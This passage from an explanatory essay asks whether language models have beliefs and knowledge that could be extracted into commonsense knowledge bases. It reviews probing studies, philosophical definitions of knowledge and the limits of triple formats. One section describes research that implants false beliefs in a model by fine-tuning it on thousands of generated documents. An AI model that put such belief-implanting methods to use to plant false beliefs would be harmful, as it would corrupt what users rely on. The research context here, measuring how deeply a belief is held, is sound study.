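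All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by some of the same researchers, tested newer and larger models without using their activations. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts, but when asked in other ways and without thinking first, they couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts. The right prompt may therefore elicit some knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question.

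The newer study also found that models are worse at producing a fact's subject from its object than the other way round, although they recognize the right answer equally well in both directions. An extraction that starts from "rain" may therefore not produce "umbrella", even if one that starts from "umbrella" produces "rain".

Ruscio and Thompson studied how a model can lose an answer before outputting it. They tested 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters on facts about entities, and checked whether the first token of the right answer stood out in the middle layers against other answers to the same kind of question. In a substantial share of failures it did, but another token had more support at the last step. When they raised the right token's support to a level typical of the model's successes, it ranked first in the majority of failures for most models. Most of the full answers were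 still wrong, so detecting a trace of an answer inside a model does not establish that the model could give it.

### How stable the internal judgements are

A probe's classifications also depend on which statements are labeled true in its training data. Dies, Maynard and colleagues measured this in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), using a method called P-StaT. They used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added two kinds that are neither true nor false. Some were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and others were about well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, the town in *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

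They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they retrained it with one of the additional kinds labelled as true, and counted the true statements that the first probe accepted and the second rejected. They call these retractions. As a control, they did the same with random numbers in place of activations from statements.

In a second test, they asked the model itself whether each statement was true, with or without 100 of the invented or fictional statements before the question. The table combines the results for 16 open models.

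| Test | Statements added | Cities (%) | Medicines (%) | Word meanings (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | invented | 2.1 | 4.5 | 32.7 |
| Probe | fictional | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Probe | random numbers | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Prompt | invented | 36.3 | 27.1 | 21.4 |
| Prompt | fictional | 26.1 | 24.6 | 18.4 |

These are shares of all the true statements, including those that the probe or the model had never accepted. Of the word meanings that the first probe accepted, the second rejected 47 percent.

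Dies and colleagues describe this as instability in the model's beliefs. That reasonably describes the prompt results, though they didn't try 100 ordinary true sentences, so part of the effect may come from putting any long list before the question. In the probe test, only the probe changes, while the model's activations stay the same. The result shows that statements about invented words produce activations much like those of true definitions, so the border between them depends on how one labels the examples.

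This matters for commonsense knowledge bases because, of the three subjects, word meanings (such as what a snozzberry is a type of) are the closest to assertions like (mango, IsA, fruit). An inspector should train several probes with different kinds of untrue statements, including nonsense, and trust a result only when all the probes give it.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted belief

It is hard to judge a test for beliefs without knowing what the model believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got around this by implanting false beliefs themselves. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They implanted 24 such claims in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and compared three methods:

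- a system prompt that argues for the claim
- direct edits to the weights
- fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, from a world where the claim is true

They measured the depth of each belief in three ways. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model to examine its beliefs critically, or had another model argue against the claim. Finally, they applied truth probes.

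Direct edits performed poorly throughout. Prompted models used the claims in their work but often abandoned them under pressure. Models fine-tuned on documents generally used the claims and maintained them under pressure, except for the most absurd ones. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

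Slocum and colleagues trained standard probes on ordinary true and false statements. The probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, even in the prompted models, which soon abandoned the claims in a debate. A probe can therefore pick up what the current text presents as true, whether or not the model holds it in other settings, so an inspector should run the probe without the extraction prompt.

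A stricter test by Slocum and colleagues gave a different result. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones. The probes identified most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning. Even when a probe identifies a false claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The generated documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording.

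Claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world were the hardest to implant. This suggests that much of a model's everyday knowledge is hard to change, although the claims in that group were mostly about science and history. Extraction researchers could also use this method. For example, they could implant the claim about cake temperature, extract a knowledge base about kitchens and check whether it contains that claim.

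### Four standards for a belief

Depth is one way to describe a belief, but it doesn't define what counts as one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether an internal representation is belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and each can be applied to the assertion (umbrella, UsedFor, keep off rain).

*Accuracy* means that the representation, as read by a probe, is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. This matters because beliefs should help explain why the model does well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with obvious matters such as whether it is raining. Everyday assertions suit this test. The probe should classify the umbrella assertion as true, along with most other undisputed ones. If the probe passes but classifies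 a false assertion as true, the model may mistakenly believe that assertion.

*Coherence* requires the probe's outputs to be consistent with one another, which one can also test in a model's answers. If the probe gives "umbrellas keep off rain" a high probability, it should give "umbrellas don't keep off rain" a low one. If it also gives "shoes protect feet" a high probability, it should give "umbrellas keep off rain and shoes protect feet" a high one, in either order.

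*Uniformity* means that the same probe works across subjects. A probe trained on statements about cities and numbers should also work on statements about umbrellas or why people go to the mall. Without uniformity, researchers would need labelled examples for every subject, so they couldn't use the probe where the answers are unknown. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity, since earlier researchers found that models represent truth differently in positive and negated statements about cities.

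*Use* means that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with an imagined test. The model reads that it is raining and must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It normally picks the umbrella. The experimenter then shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side. If the model now picks the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. If it still picks the umbrella, the probe may have found something that correlates with truth but doesn't affect what the model does.

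Use is the hardest standard to test, because nobody fully understands how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that affects its output. It is also the only standard for which an extracted knowledge base provides no evidence.

### Five definitions of knowledge

Knowledge usually requires that a belief be true, among other conditions. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. The last column applies them to the umbrella assertion.

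| Definition | What it requires | Test for the umbrella assertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True belief | The statement is true, and the model accepts it, accepts all that follows from it and accepts nothing that contradicts it | Ask about everything it implies, such as who stays dry in a shower |
| Justified true belief | The model has a true belief and a justification for it | Ask for the reasons and check them, or trace the belief to training text that states it |
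| Knowledge as a basic concept | The statement is in the model's store of knowledge | On the loosest reading, the model only has to state it |
| Intellectual virtue | The model has a true belief, and aiming at the truth is what produced it | Show that it comes from reliable text and not from a guess based on how often "umbrella" and "rain" occur together |
| Predictive accuracy | The belief leads to correct predictions on relevant matters | Check predictions about wet clothes, but not about everything that follows |

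Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mainly philosophers and computer scientists. The definitions based on justification and virtue were the most popular. The virtue definition had the support of 62 percent of the philosophers and 57 percent of the computer scientists. The third definition was the least popular, and 84 percent of the philosophers rejected it. Yet on its loosest reading, it is the only definition that an assertion can meet without further tests, just by being in an extracted knowledge base.

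In a 2024 survey on whether language models know anything at present, 11 percent of the philosophers said yes and 54 percent said no. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34 percent saying yes and 31 percent saying no. Opinions may have changed since then with newer models. Giordano and Razniewski wrote in 2026 that researchers had still not agreed on a definition of knowledge, and they describe a model's knowledge purely in terms of its output.

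The strict version of true belief is very hard to meet. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Under the first definition, the model therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, because its answers contradict each other. It does know this under the last definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" leads to correct predictions nearly every time. Most people would probably give the same four answers, and would explain that they meant mammals in general. Much of common sense consists of generalizations like this, so a definition that allows exceptions suits it better.

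### The view that there is nothing to know

Some philosophers think the search is a mistake. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, write that "the map does not know the way home". They see a language model as a tool, and think only the people who make and use it have knowledge. They add that prediction isn't the same as understanding causes. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall can learn that green follows red without knowing that the lights come from a traffic signal outside, or what would stop them. People learn about causes by acting in the world, which a model doesn't do.

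On this view, an entry in an extracted base, such as the one about umbrellas, records only that the model tends to produce certain words after certain others, and calling the entry a belief adds nothing to that description.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply to a related argument, that a model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. They answer that what a system was trained to do is different from how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and keeping track of the truth helped them do that. Keeping track of the truth may also help models predict text, but whether they do so has to be tested by experiment.

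Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes a middle position based on the philosopher Martin Davies's work. A system has explicit knowledge if it looks up stored rules, as Cyc does. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, whatever happens inside. It has tacit knowledge, which falls between the two, if no one can read the rule directly from the system but some internal structure corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge and that there is preliminary evidence that some do. In one experiment, researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

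That example is weaker evidence than it appears, since Slocum and colleagues found that direct edits rarely produce a coherent belief. Their fine-tuned models are better evidence, because a model that learns from documents that cakes bake at 450°F and then programs an oven accordingly has learned more than to repeat a sentence.

None of this answers the point about tools, because a map can also have an internal structure that matters. But someone inspecting a model can leave that point open. They need to know whether an entry in the knowledge base predicts what the model will do elsewhere, for example in a story, a plan or a piece of code. The deflationary view is right that the base on its own shows only conformity, and showing more requires experiments on the model.

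### What "birds fly" leaves out

A three-part assertion couldn't fully express a model's internal representation of birds, even if that representation were accurate. For example, (bird, CapableOf, fly) is a sensible entry in any commonsense knowledge base, but it leaves out most of what people know about birds flying.

An extracted assertion such as "birds can fly" doesn't record how general it is, though people understand it to mean that most birds fly. A knowledge base can add a typicality score, but a score of 0.9 could mean that nine in ten birds fly, that nine in ten raters accepted the statement, or that the model's confidence in it is 90 percent. Probes have the same problem. If a probe gives "birds can fly" a probability of 0.8, the model may be uncertain, or it may represent the statement as true with exceptions. Probes trained only on clearly true and clearly false statements can't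 distinguish these two cases.

Exceptions need their own entries, such as (penguin, NotCapableOf, fly), but most relation sets have few or no negative relations. Without that entry, a program that joins (penguin, IsA, bird) with (bird, CapableOf, fly) will conclude that penguins fly. Adding it creates a contradiction, so the program also needs a rule that the more specific statement takes precedence. The language model may handle penguins correctly, in which case the mistake comes from the knowledge base's format.

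Context is even harder to represent, because no list of exceptions is ever complete. A sparrow can't fly if it has just hatched, has a broken wing or is in a small box. One could store each case as a longer subject, such as "bird with a broken wing". Some knowledge bases instead add a field for place or time. Others store whole sentences, which can hold more information, including words like "usually" and "unless", but are harder to count, merge and join.

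Skill can't be expressed as statements. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and Fierro and colleagues set the second kind aside. For a language model, the relevant skill is using what it has learned about flying. Given a story in which a cat creeps up on a sparrow, a capable model will have the sparrow take off, but if the story mentioned a broken wing earlier, it will have the sparrow hop under a bush instead. Testing for this skill requires giving the model such a story to continue.
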